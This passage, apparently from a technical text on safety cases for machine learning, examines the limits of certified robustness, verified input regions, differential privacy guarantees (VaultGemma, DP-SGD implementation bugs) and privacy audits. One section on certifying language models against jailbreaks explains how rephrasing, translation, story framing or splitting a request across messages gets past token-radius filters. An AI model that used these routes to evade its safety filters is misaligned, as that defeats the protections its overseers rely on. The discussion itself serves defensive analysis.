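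### What a radius leaves out

There is no formula like the odds formula for a certified radius. To get a probability of harm from the radius, engineers would need to know how often an input will change by more than the radius and how often such a change leads to a wrong answer.

Distance is a poor guide to the second figure. In the earlier smoothing example, the classifier labelled 90% of the noisy copies "cat" with σ = 0.5, which certified a radius of 0.64. For an image with 150,528 colour values, noise of that size moves each copy a distance of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius. These random changes usually did not alter the original classifier's label, yet a chosen change just outside the radius might alter the smoothed classifier's label. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and a radius describes only the worst direction.

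For accidental changes, engineers can at least measure how often the change stays within the certified radius. If a camera's errors do so in 999 of 1,000 test photographs, the certificate covers most of the errors the camera will make. This is harder to estimate for attackers, because the size of a change rarely reflects the effort it takes. Someone who uploads an image file can change it by a distance of 6 as easily as by 0.6. Distance can reflect cost when changing the input takes money. If a bank's fraud detector uses the account balance, and the bank has certified that no change below £5,000 affects the result, a fraudster needs at least £5,000 to change it. The bank would still have to estimate how many fraudsters have that much.

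Verified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies. It is also not the probability of withstanding an attack when the attacker can choose the image, because the attacker will pick one that the classifier mislabels or can't certify.

### What share of real demands a region covers

In safety engineering, a "demand" is an occasion on which a system has to act. The share of demands that fall inside a verified input region can be very different from the share of possible inputs that do. Suppose the warehouse robot's sensor reads distances up to 10 metres and its speed never exceeds 3 metres per second. The stopping-distance formula worked out earlier then requires braking in only about 8% of the combinations of distance and speed. A proof that covered the other 92% would cover none of the situations in which the robot has to brake.

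The engineers' original box, with distances of 1 to 2 metres and speeds of 2 to 3 metres per second, contains about a sixth of the combinations that require braking. But if the robot slows to 1 metre per second wherever people walk, the box covers none of the demands that could injure someone.

Engineers can use records from real operation to turn a region into a probability of failure. Suppose they prove that the robot brakes throughout a larger region, then log 1,000 demands, all inside it. If future demands resemble these and are independent, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% will fall outside the region. Since the proof rules out failures inside it, they can be equally confident that the network will fail on fewer than 0.3% of demands.

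A proof that the network behaves correctly inside a region can be converted into a bound on its failure rate, but the bound is weak. At 200 demands a day, it still allows a failure every other day. Showing that the failure rate is below one per million demands would take about 3 million logged demands, all inside the region. The network may well behave correctly outside the region too, so tests there could lower the estimate.

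### How much harm is tolerable

Once the officer has a probability, someone still has to judge how bad the event would be. A patient is harmed much less if an insurer learns of an old broken wrist than if an employer learns the patient has HIV, even if both disclosures are equally likely. Cyffers pointed out that no privacy score can capture such differences. Wrong answers also vary in severity, since a robot that brakes for a shadow wastes a few seconds, but one that fails to brake may break someone's leg.

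Choosing how to measure an increase in risk also involves a judgement. If an attacker's suspicion goes from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, it has grown tenfold but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A rise from 50% to 60% is a relative increase of only a fifth, but it may be enough for an employer to act on. Kazan and colleagues cite critics who think people should care mainly about the absolute increase, and show that differential privacy limits both the absolute and the relative increase. They leave the organisation to choose between them.

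The thresholds in this research are mostly placeholders. Swanberg and colleagues say they chose their 5% threshold arbitrarily, and Kulynych and colleagues took their false-alarm rates from scientific convention. Ted thinks a compelling use of data can justify a weaker guarantee, and that the final decision is always a matter of judgement.

The limit depends on who sets it, because the company and the hospital gain from an accurate model while the patients bear most of the risk of disclosure. A limit of one in a thousand per patient may sound strict to the officer, but it would still allow an average of 50 disclosures among 50,000 patients. Patients with a diagnosis they want to keep private might prefer a much lower limit, and others might accept a higher one if the model kept them from being sent home too early.

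## Where the threat model and the actual risk part

The hospital can convert ε into a limit on what an insurer learns, but that limit applies only to harm inside the guarantee's threat model. For example, harm from Google's language model VaultGemma might fall outside that threat model. Google explained what the model's guarantee leaves out, and other researchers then aimed an attack at that gap.

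### VaultGemma's guarantee

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has one billion parameters and was trained on the same data as Google's earlier Gemma 2, about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its guarantee has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together into one.

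In the blog post *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha and McKenna explain that with this unit, the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. They add that a guarantee for each user would be better wherever a developer can tell which data belongs to which user.

Google also tested the model (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The researchers drew about a million passages uniformly from the sources of the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even allowing for differences of up to 10%. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some of its passages.

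The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI* says that even if Google had trained the model on confidential documents, nobody could in theory reconstruct them. That is about right for a short document that appears once, but the article omits the privacy unit. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues count each repeat as a separate unit. A document that exists in one place on the web could therefore have seven times the ε that Google states.

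### Extracting frequent text

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) repeated Google's test with passages that a model is more likely to memorize. It used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. In the Pile, the first 50 tokens of each passage are always followed by the same 50 tokens.

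| Model | Private training | Exact match | Match within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Yes | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | No | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | No | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | No | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 of the passages exactly. With five attempts per passage, its rate rose to 9.8%. One published example is the second half of a hash, a long string of apparently random characters that programmers use to check a file. Another is standard code that comes with new iPhone apps. Neither example is sensitive, but a model that can memorize a hash could also memorize a phone number.

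According to *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023), the benchmark's organisers kept only passages that an older model, GPT-Neo, had already completed, so the 7.6% is not a rate for ordinary text. Google's zero is weak evidence about frequent text, because a uniform sample consists mostly of passages that occur once or a few times. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* describes the same mismatch elsewhere, with developers testing text that a model may have little tendency to memorize while outside researchers look for the text that is easiest to extract.

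Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm that it contained these passages. A correct completion does not prove that a passage was in the data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested a model on 1,000 sequences that the researchers had removed from its training data, and the model still completed a significant number of them word for word.

The table also doesn't measure how much differential privacy helped. The Gemma 2 model has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models memorize more. Llama is the same size as VaultGemma but has different training data. VaultGemma is also worse at predicting text, which would lower its score on predictable passages even if differential privacy had no effect on memorization.

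In a second experiment, Diwan and colleagues gave VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "You can reach Mark at phone number:". Through a web search, they could match details in two of the answers to real people. In one, the model gave a council employee's full name, employer and an email address that exists. Again, they could not show that the details came from the training data. The resulting 1% rate is also very rough, because the 200 prompts were built from six templates and ten first names, which make only 60 different prompts, and the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

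### Why both results fit the theorem

Group privacy explains how VaultGemma could pass Google's test, reproduce frequent text and still satisfy its guarantee. The earlier rule, that ε becomes kε for a group of k units, assumed δ = 0. To include δ, we can remove the k sequences one at a time. Each removal multiplies the previous bound by e^ε and adds another δ, so the additive terms sum to

δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

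*Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) quotes a looser version, with k·e^(kε)·δ as the additive term. The table uses the sharper version with VaultGemma's parameters. The last column applies an extraction bound from *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026), which proves that an attacker's chance of recovering a secret is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the record, plus δ. In that column, the secret is a random nine-digit number and the attacker gets one guess.

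| Sequences containing the text | Largest probability ratio | Additive term | Highest chance of recovering the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.00000000011 | 1 in 130 million |
| 5 | 22,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.002% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.00002 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 485 million | 0.008 | 49% |
| 13 | 196 billion | 3.4 | No limit |

An additive term of 3.4 makes the bound vacuous, because no probability exceeds 1. If a text appears in 13 or more sequences, this calculation doesn't rule out the model reproducing it every time. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) found a paragraph that occurs far more often, 40,382 times in the Pile, and *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* found duplicates in all four common language datasets it examined.

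Five copies alone could not explain the hash. Under Google's guarantee, they could multiply the chance of VaultGemma producing it by at most about 22,000 and add less than one in a million, and the chance of guessing the string was practically zero to begin with. If Google's proof holds and VaultGemma learned the hash from its training data, the hash was almost certainly in many more than five sequences. That is plausible, because five is only the minimum number of copies in the Pile, and many web pages include the same files. The iPhone code is easier to explain because a model can partly predict it from similar code.

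Che and colleagues improve on the generic bound by calculating the exact worst case for k copies when δ = 0. At ε = 1 and k = 2, an attacker's detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 63 percentage points, compared with 76 under the generic rule. At ε = 2 and k = 5, both limits are above 99 points, so the improvement no longer helps. Analysing the training program itself might help more. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* points out that training draws examples at random, so the copies in a group rarely all influence the same step.

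For a safety case, the officer needs to know how many units can contain the same secret. Google's guarantee strongly protects a sentence that someone posted once, but it may not protect a home address that a dozen websites have copied at all, even though the person living there may have more reason to worry.

#### Data that a hospital adds later

Google suggests on VaultGemma's information page that developers could train the model further on sensitive data in fields such as health care, where the base model must not carry risks from its original training. The model's privacy guarantee would help protect the people whose text Google collected, but not the patients whose records a hospital adds.

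Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured this second risk. They fine-tuned VaultGemma and three other small models on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted each model with the text preceding each address or number and checked whether the model completed it. When fine-tuned without privacy protection, VaultGemma reproduced 6.3% of the items repeated 20 times and 45.8% of those repeated 50 times. Gemma 2 reproduced 46.9% of the items repeated only five times.

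When Noor and colleagues used differential privacy with ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts across all four models. The generic bound could not have guaranteed this, since its additive term exceeds 1 once an item appears four times. With this protection, VaultGemma's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about the rate expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Noor and colleagues also warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

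In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha proposed a narrower threat model in which the developer protects a specific set of added data from extraction. This would suit the hospital well because it knows which records belong to which patient. It can therefore make the patient the privacy unit and avoid most of the problem with copies.

Even then, a privacy guarantee would not cover false medical statements. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma averaged 39.5% for factual accuracy on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 of the same size. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. But a hospital that wanted a chatbot for patients might reasonably worry more about false statements than about extraction.

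### What a certified radius covers

Cullen and colleagues state two limits of certified radii as theorems. The first is that a wrong answer can also have a certificate. Suppose an attacker alters the scan of a bag containing a knife by a distance of 3, and the smoothed classifier then labels 90% of the noisy copies "no knife". With σ = 0.5, this wrong answer gets a radius of 0.64, the same radius as a harmless bag with the same vote.

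Altered images may tend to get smaller radii because they often lie close to a boundary between labels. Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. They think the only reliable information an operator can act on today is that an input has no certificate. This view is too pessimistic if the attacker has to stay within the radius, but the airport would need separate evidence that the attacker is limited in this way.

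#### Changing the norm

The second theorem concerns an attacker who measures distance differently from the developer. Suppose a developer has certified a radius r in the ℓp norm for an input with d values. If the attacker uses an ℓq norm with q larger than p, the certificate is guaranteed to cover only changes with an ℓq norm of up to r × d^(1/q − 1/p). For an ℓ2 certificate and an ℓ∞ attacker, this limit is r/√d.

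A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore covers an ℓ∞ change of only 0.64/388, or 0.00165, which is about 0.4 of a level on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. An attacker who raises every value by one level, which nobody would see, leaves the certified region.

The attack may still fail, since the theorem shows only where the certificate stops. An ℓ2 certificate for an ImageNet photograph would need a radius of about 12.2 to cover every change of up to 8 levels per pixel value, the common ℓ∞ standard. Cohen and colleagues certified a radius of 3 for only 12% of ImageNet photographs.

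Converting an ℓ∞ guarantee to an ℓ2 guarantee also loses protection. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because the attacker could put the whole change into one value. Developers could certify the same classifier in several norms, as Cullen and colleagues discuss, but each extra certificate takes more computation.

#### Rotations, patches and real changes

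Some changes are so far outside the radius that converting between norms makes no difference. For example, if an image is black on the left half and white on the right, rotating it by one degree changes it by an ℓ2 distance of more than 20, over thirty times the radius of 0.64, although a person might not notice.

A patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, alters a small area as much as the attacker likes. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by the maximum amount, a distance of 1.7, which is already outside the radius of 0.64. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels takes up less than 1% of the image but can change it by a distance of about 35. A developer who is worried about stickers needs a proof that covers any sticker up to a given area, however large the distance.

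The opposite problem occurs when the radius includes changes that should alter the classifier's answer. Suppose an early tumour brightens 25 pixels of a grey-scale lung scan by 13 levels each. The scans with and without the tumour are about 0.25 apart. If a classifier correctly labels the clear scan "healthy" with a certified radius of 0.64, the certificate guarantees that it will wrongly label the scan with the tumour "healthy" too. A larger radius would mean more missed tumours for this classifier, although Cullen and colleagues write that larger certificates inherently decrease the risk of attack.

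### Certificates for prompts

Language models take text as input, so certificates for prompts usually count changed characters or tokens. Most are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The first was SmoothLLM, which copies a prompt several times, changes random characters in each copy and combines the model's responses. This helps because many jailbreaks contain an optimised string that stops working when a few characters change.

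SmoothLLM's original proof assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds in practice. In tests of attacks that use optimised strings and attacks that rely on meaning, their success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed but did not drop abruptly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that enough changes defeat an attack with a stated probability.

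Suppose altering a jailbreak prompt has an 80% chance of defeating the attack. If the system takes a majority vote among 11 independently altered copies, it defeats the attack about 98.8% of the time. This figure is more realistic than a promise of certainty, but it depends on the 80%, which developers must estimate from attacks they already have. The 80% could be too high for a new kind of jailbreak that survives spelling errors, and then the guarantee would not hold.

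*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (February 2026) describes a method whose radius is measured in token edits. The method separates the tokens that carry a prompt's meaning from those that give it structure, then makes many copies of the prompt that each keep only a few of the meaningful tokens. It labels the prompt "safe" or "harmful", or abstains. An edited token can affect only the copies that include it.

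Suppose a prompt has 100 meaningful tokens, each copy keeps 10 at random, and 95% of the copies are labeled "harmful". If an attacker replaces three tokens, about 27% of the copies will contain at least one of them. Even if all of those switch to "safe", 68% are still labeled "harmful". The majority label holds for any five replacements but could change with six, so the radius is five. Keeping more tokens in each copy makes the labels more accurate but shrinks the radius, which falls to zero if every token is kept.

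Few people who want to get round a filter would limit themselves to changing five words. They can rephrase the request, translate it, set it inside a story or spread it over several messages, and each of these changes most of the tokens but keeps the purpose. Ordinary users also phrase the same question in very different ways. A token radius therefore covers attacks that need a precise string much better than attacks that depend on persuasion.

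Cullen and colleagues' first theorem matters here too. If someone words a harmful request so that the filter labels it "safe", the certificate shows that small edits would not change that label. The certificate covers only the filter's label, so the developer needs other evidence about what the language model will write once a prompt gets through.

### Inputs that leave a verified region

Verified input regions have an advantage when a network has few inputs, because the system can check whether the proof applies. The warehouse robot needs only four comparisons to tell whether its distance and speed readings lie inside the verified box. If they don't, it can brake without running the network.

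This works only if the region is wide enough for normal use. With the engineers' original box, which ends at 2 metres, the rule would stop the robot in an empty aisle. The system also needs a safe action to take outside the region, such as stopping, which a robot can do but an aircraft that relies on ACAS Xu cannot.

The check also misses conditions that the network does not measure. On the wet floor, for example, both readings can be inside the region while the brakes work half as well as the engineers assumed. To detect this, the robot could measure how quickly it slows down each time it brakes. If it slows at only 2 metres per second squared instead of 4, it must keep below about 2.2 metres per second to stop within the 1.8 metres assumed for full speed. It should test its brakes at the start of each shift so that it can detect weak braking before an emergency.

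Networks that take images as input are harder to check. In the taxiway benchmark, satellite navigation could check whether the aircraft's position and heading are within their limits, but no instrument measures the two generator inputs that represent changes in the surroundings. Developers can train a second model to flag unfamiliar images, but that model also makes mistakes.

Suppose one image in 1,000 is outside the region the proof covers, and the second model catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 images, it catches 95 and misses 5, and it raises 999 false alarms. An operator facing more than ten false alarms for every real one may start to ignore all the alarms. The five missed images go to the network without proof that it will handle them correctly. The safety case therefore needs a measured error rate for the second model as well as the proof.

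Engineers can also watch for gradual changes in how people use the system. If they approved the robot assuming that fewer than 0.3% of demands would fall outside the region, they would expect about three or fewer in the next 1,000. If they logged twelve, chance would be a very poor explanation, because at a rate of 0.3% a count that high would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 such periods. Perhaps the warehouse has moved its shelves closer together or started a night shift with fewer lights. Before relying on the 0.3% again, the engineers would have to find the cause and either extend the proof or restrict the robot.

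## Whether the proof holds for the system that runs

A guarantee can also fail against an attacker it is supposed to cover if the program that runs differs from the procedure in the proof. Most proofs of differential privacy assume exact real numbers and perfectly random noise, and a computer has neither. The hospital's company could have a correct proof that its training method satisfies ε = 8 and still run a program whose real ε is much larger.

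### Noise with gaps in it

A computer usually stores a number in 64 bits, so it can represent only some of the real numbers and has to round the rest. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that this rounding can break a privacy guarantee. To add noise to a count, a standard program picks a random number between 0 and 1, takes its logarithm and multiplies the result by a constant. Because of rounding, some noise values come up too often and others never come up. The gaps fall in different places when the true count is 100 than when it is 101, so some outputs are possible with only one of the two counts. Mironov compares this to adding noise that is always even, in which case an odd output would reveal that the true count is odd, however large the noise.

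In one of Mironov's examples, a single answer with a nominal ε of one in a million let an attacker rule out one of two neighbouring databases almost 40% of the time. All four general-purpose systems for differential privacy then available were vulnerable. Mironov attacked one of them, PINQ, and reconstructed a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries, while the nominal total ε stayed below one in a million.

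Rounding the noise before adding it does not help. If the program rounds noise to whole numbers and the true answer is either 100 or 100.5, the digits after the decimal point of the output reveal which. Mironov instead rounds the sum, and proves that this restores the guarantee with a very slightly larger ε.

Rounding can also make one person's influence larger than the proof assumes. Mironov describes a sum of about a billion numbers in which one person's value rises by 1 and the computed total rises by 129. The extra 1 pushes the running total into a range where the computer's numbers are farther apart, and the many tiny subtractions that follow are all lost to rounding. Noise that would hide a change of 1 is far too small to hide a change of 129. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) reports that every library it examined set the noise for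 sums as if computers added exactly.

Repairs have sometimes failed too. Several libraries invented their own protection against Mironov's attack, but *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) describes a new attack that works on three of them: IBM's diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP. Slides from a 2023 USENIX talk list OpenDP as repaired, diffprivlib as still vulnerable for most kinds of noise, and SmartNoise Core as abandoned.

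*Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) extends Mironov's idea to the Gaussian noise that developers use when training networks, which is why these attacks matter to the hospital. The paper also studies leaks through the time a program takes to generate noise, but an insurer who only downloads the finished model cannot time its training.

### Random samples and shuffled batches

A larger error can come from how the program selects records. DP-SGD, the standard method for training a network with differential privacy, processes the data in small batches. For each record in a batch, it calculates how that record would change the model and shrinks any change larger than a limit C. It then sums the changes and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C. Training on a batch reveals less about a patient if the attacker doesn't know whether the batch included the patient's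 record, and the proof uses this uncertainty to establish a stronger privacy guarantee.

The usual proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which the program decides at random at each step whether to include each record, independently of the others. The resulting batches vary in size, which is awkward for machine-learning software, so most programs shuffle the records and cut them into equal batches instead. "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy", which introduced DP-SGD in 2016, acknowledges shuffling in practice and assuming independent sampling to make the analysis easier.

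Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much it can matter when a program shuffles its data but the accounting assumes Poisson sampling. In their example, the program goes through the data once in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The accounting gives an ε below 1.96, but the real ε is above 10.99. One record can then change a probability by a factor of more than 59,000, while the reported ε allows a factor of about 7. With more noise (σ = 1.3), the reported ε is below 0.031 and the real one is above 0.26.

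Part of the difference comes from how many records the program uses. Under Poisson sampling, each record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering each batch, which leaves about 37% of the records unused, while shuffling uses every record exactly once. At σ = 0.5, shuffling was hardly better than taking the records in a fixed order, for which ε is about 11.

Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, also found substantial gaps over several passes through the data, and devised a practical way to use Poisson sampling on large datasets. VaultGemma's developers adopted this method. According to *VaultGemma*, they began with equal batches, then switched to Poisson sampling and padded or trimmed each batch to a fixed size. Their program uses the sampling that their proof requires. However, *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) found that leading programs often shuffled while reporting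 guarantees for Poisson sampling, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large ones still shuffle.

The hospital's officer can ask the company which method it used. If it used shuffling, it has to recalculate ε, and the correct value may be far higher than 8.

#### Dividing by the number of records

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes another step that the usual proof leaves out. Many programs divide the noisy sum by a batch size that they calculate from the number of records. If the hospital removes one of its 50,000 patients, the divisor shrinks and the noise in the result grows by about 0.002%. Nobody could detect that in a single value, but each training step may update millions of values, each with its own noise, so an attacker who sees the updates can measure the noise level very precisely.

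Wang and colleagues audited the programs behind four published methods on small datasets and found more leakage than the standard guarantee allows. They argue that the guarantee can be much weaker on large datasets too, while other researchers consider the problem serious only for small ones. The company can avoid the dispute by fixing the divisor without looking at the data. Division is then harmless post-processing, as it is when the guarantee compares datasets of equal size, where one patient's record replaces another's.

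### Ordinary programming mistakes

Many faults have nothing to do with the limits of computers. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source privacy libraries and report 13 violations in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs by one record and forces those steps to return the same outputs as before. If the program behaves differently anywhere else, private data has leaked into a part that should not depend on it. The tool also checks whether the numbers going into each noisy step differ between the two runs by more than the program declared.

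One library cleaned the data to remove extreme values and then calculated its result from the uncleaned data. Another ran two private procedures on the same column but counted the privacy loss of only one. In a third, the noise could fall to zero under certain settings. Cebere and colleagues stopped testing each program at the first fault they found, so the faulty programs may have others. They found no faults in the parts of Google's and OpenDP's libraries that they tested, but they stress that passing does not prove a program correct, because a bug may appear only with data that nobody tried.

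Programming languages that can prove a program private would rule out whole classes of these mistakes. Cebere and colleagues say that few practitioners use such languages because they are hard to learn and to fit into existing systems. It is easier to build the program only from components that experts have checked, as OpenDP allows, but a company with a large existing system may have to rewrite much of it.

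### How an audit tests a claimed epsilon

An audit can reveal a fault without anyone knowing where to look. The auditor trains many models with a certain record and many without it, then tries to tell them apart. Let t be the share of models with the record that the attack correctly identifies, and f the share without it that the attack wrongly flags. Differential privacy requires t to be at most e^ε × f + δ, so

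ε ≥ ln((t − δ)/f).

If this lower bound exceeds the claimed ε, the claim is false. The auditor has to allow for chance by using cautious estimates, low for t and high for f.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested a method that had reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21, about thirty times better than the previous best. They added one mislabelled digit to the data and trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without. Their attack flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and 174 of those trained without it. If ε were really 0.21, an attack with 174 false alarms could have made only about 216 correct detections. Even with very cautious estimates of both rates, the real ε had to be above 2.79.

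The program divided by the batch size once too often when it calculated how much noise to add, so the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size in this test. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They note that training 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

A claim of a large ε is much harder to refute this way. Even if an attack never made a mistake, testing it on 1,000 models without the record would show only that its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3%, which gives a lower bound on ε of about 5.8. To show that the hospital's real ε is above 8, an auditor with a perfect attack would need about 9,000 models with a patient's record and 9,000 without. An audit is therefore less likely to catch a company's false claim when the guarantee it claims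 is weak.

#### When the audit nearly reaches the proof

In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of training runs to two. Their auditor watches every update during training and plants an artificial one, so each step of a run provides evidence. They also assume that the noise has the intended Gaussian shape, which lets them use common outcomes to infer how often rare ones occur.

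| What the auditor tested | Claimed ε | What the auditor saw | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method with too little noise | 0.21 | Finished models | 2.79 |
| Correct training on small photographs | 8 | Every update | 7.09, or 5.80 with a more cautious statistical method |
| Correct training on small photographs | 8 | Finished models | About 1.6 |
| One training step with a deliberate bug | 1.27 | That step | More than 35 |

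The audit's result of 7.09 leaves little room for a tighter proof if the attacker sees every update. It also makes a large error in the noise unlikely, but it gives no such assurance about the sampling. Nasr and colleagues warn that their audit would probably miss a program that selects records in a biased way.

The 1.6 is harder to interpret because the finished model may reveal less, or the attack may be too weak. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* notes that nearly tight audits now exist for finished models too, so 1.6 would be a poor basis for telling patients that the real ε is far below 8.

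#### Audits of large models

Nobody can train a large language model thousands of times, so researchers have recently tried to learn more from one run. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write unusual but plausible records. They plant 3,000 of these in the training data, keep 3,000 similar ones out, and check whether the trained model treats the two groups differently. They recommend planting the records in the run that produces the model for release, so that the audit tests that model. Since the records are invented, developers can also plant some of them several times without exposing anyone, and see how quickly protection weakens with repetition. The main results are for models trained without differential privacy, so they do not show how close the audit would come to a proved ε.

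*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that needs no planted records. It compares random identifiers that were already in the training text with new ones of the same kind, so an outsider could test a model after its release. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines why single-run audits can underestimate the true ε for some algorithms. For the hospital, planting invented patients would be an easy way to check for serious mistakes, but a clean result could not confirm that ε is 8.

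### Rounding errors in certificates

Rounding can also break a robustness certificate. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for images that lie just inside a certified radius but get a different label. They found the direction in which the label changes soonest, moved almost as far as the radius allows, and then tried many of the nearest numbers that the computer can represent. The attack succeeded on up to 15% of images for a small network that reads handwritten digits, and on more than half of the inputs for some simple linear classifiers. The rates fell but stayed above zero when they also ruled out rounding errors in measuring the distance. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard had already shown that rounding could defeat verified networks, but their attack needed specially prepared networks or images.

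An attacker gains almost nothing if the true radius is a ten-trillionth smaller than the certified one. But the error grows with the size of the network and the input, and Jin and colleagues found cases in which subtracting 0.1 from the radius was not enough to correct for it. To fix this, they calculate every step twice, once rounding down and once rounding up, so that the exact value always lies between the two results, and report the lower end as the radius. This takes more computation and gives slightly smaller radii.

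Programs that verify input regions make mistakes too. Verifiers gave wrong answers in several past rounds of VNN-COMP, the verification contest, despite the heavy penalty for them. The organisers can easily check a claim that a property fails by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A false claim that a property holds is harder to catch, and can go unnoticed unless somebody finds a violation that the verifier missed.

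### Proofs that a second program can check

A proof-producing verifier reduces this risk by supplying, with each answer, a proof that a much simpler program can check. The warehouse robot's network shows what such a proof can look like. For distances of 1 to 2 metres and speeds of 2 to 3 metres per second, both hidden units are positive, and the braking score can be written as

b = 1 + 1.5(v − 2) + 1.5(2 − d).

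Neither bracket can be negative, because v is at least 2 and d is at most 2. The score is therefore at least 1, above the braking threshold of 0.4. Even if a complicated program found the two multipliers of 1.5, anyone can check them with school algebra. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding does not affect the proof.

Proofs for larger networks can take much more storage and time to check. A hidden unit can be zero in one part of the region and positive in another, and the proof then has to treat the two parts separately. With 300 hidden units, as in the collision-avoidance networks, there may be a huge number of cases. The verifier has to store a proof for each case it cannot rule out more quickly, and the checker has to check every stored proof.

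Developers can instead prove once that the verifying program is correct, as *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* does for certified radii. They then don't need a separate proof for every answer, but the program is harder to write and change. AI has made this kind of work much easier.

Both remedies leave a small gap, because the proof uses exact arithmetic and the robot's computer still rounds. For this robot, rounding would change the score by a few millionths at most, and the score is at least 0.6 above the threshold. Engineers can close the gap by proving a limit on the rounding error and requiring a larger margin. If they later compress the network to fit a cheaper chip, its numbers change and they have to verify it again.

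### Repairs and new versions

These faults are easier to deal with than a mistaken threat model. A reviewer can find them by reading the program or running tests, without predicting what insurers will do in twenty years. The correction is often only a few lines long, but it can reduce accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues corrected the noise in the method they had tested, its accuracy fell significantly. The hospital's company might likewise find that its model is no longer useful at a true ε of 8.

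Checking the program can add only limited support to the case for publishing. If the officer became certain that the program does what the proof assumes, the overall confidence calculated earlier would rise only from about 66% to about 73%, because the doubts about the other claims would remain. But finding a serious bug would leave the company with no guarantee.

Software changes can introduce faults. Cebere and colleagues traced one violation to a move between software packages, in which the new package used half the correct value from the original research code. Wang and colleagues found that Opacus, Meta's library for private training, has changed how it divides the noisy sum at least twice. If the company updates such a library after an audit, the audit no longer covers the program that trains the model. The safety case should therefore list the exact software versions it covers, and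 the company should repeat the quick tests after every change and the audit whenever the training code changes.

The timing matters more for the hospital than for the warehouse. Engineers who find a fault in the robot's software can stop the robot and install a corrected version, but the hospital cannot recall a published model whose noise was too small.

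## A deployment argument that uses a guarantee, worked through

Suppose the hospital turns down the readmission model, and the same company offers instead to fine-tune (further train) an open language model on the notes of the same 50,000 patients. Doctors at any hospital would be able to use the model to draft discharge letters. This time the privacy officer writes the safety case before the company starts work.

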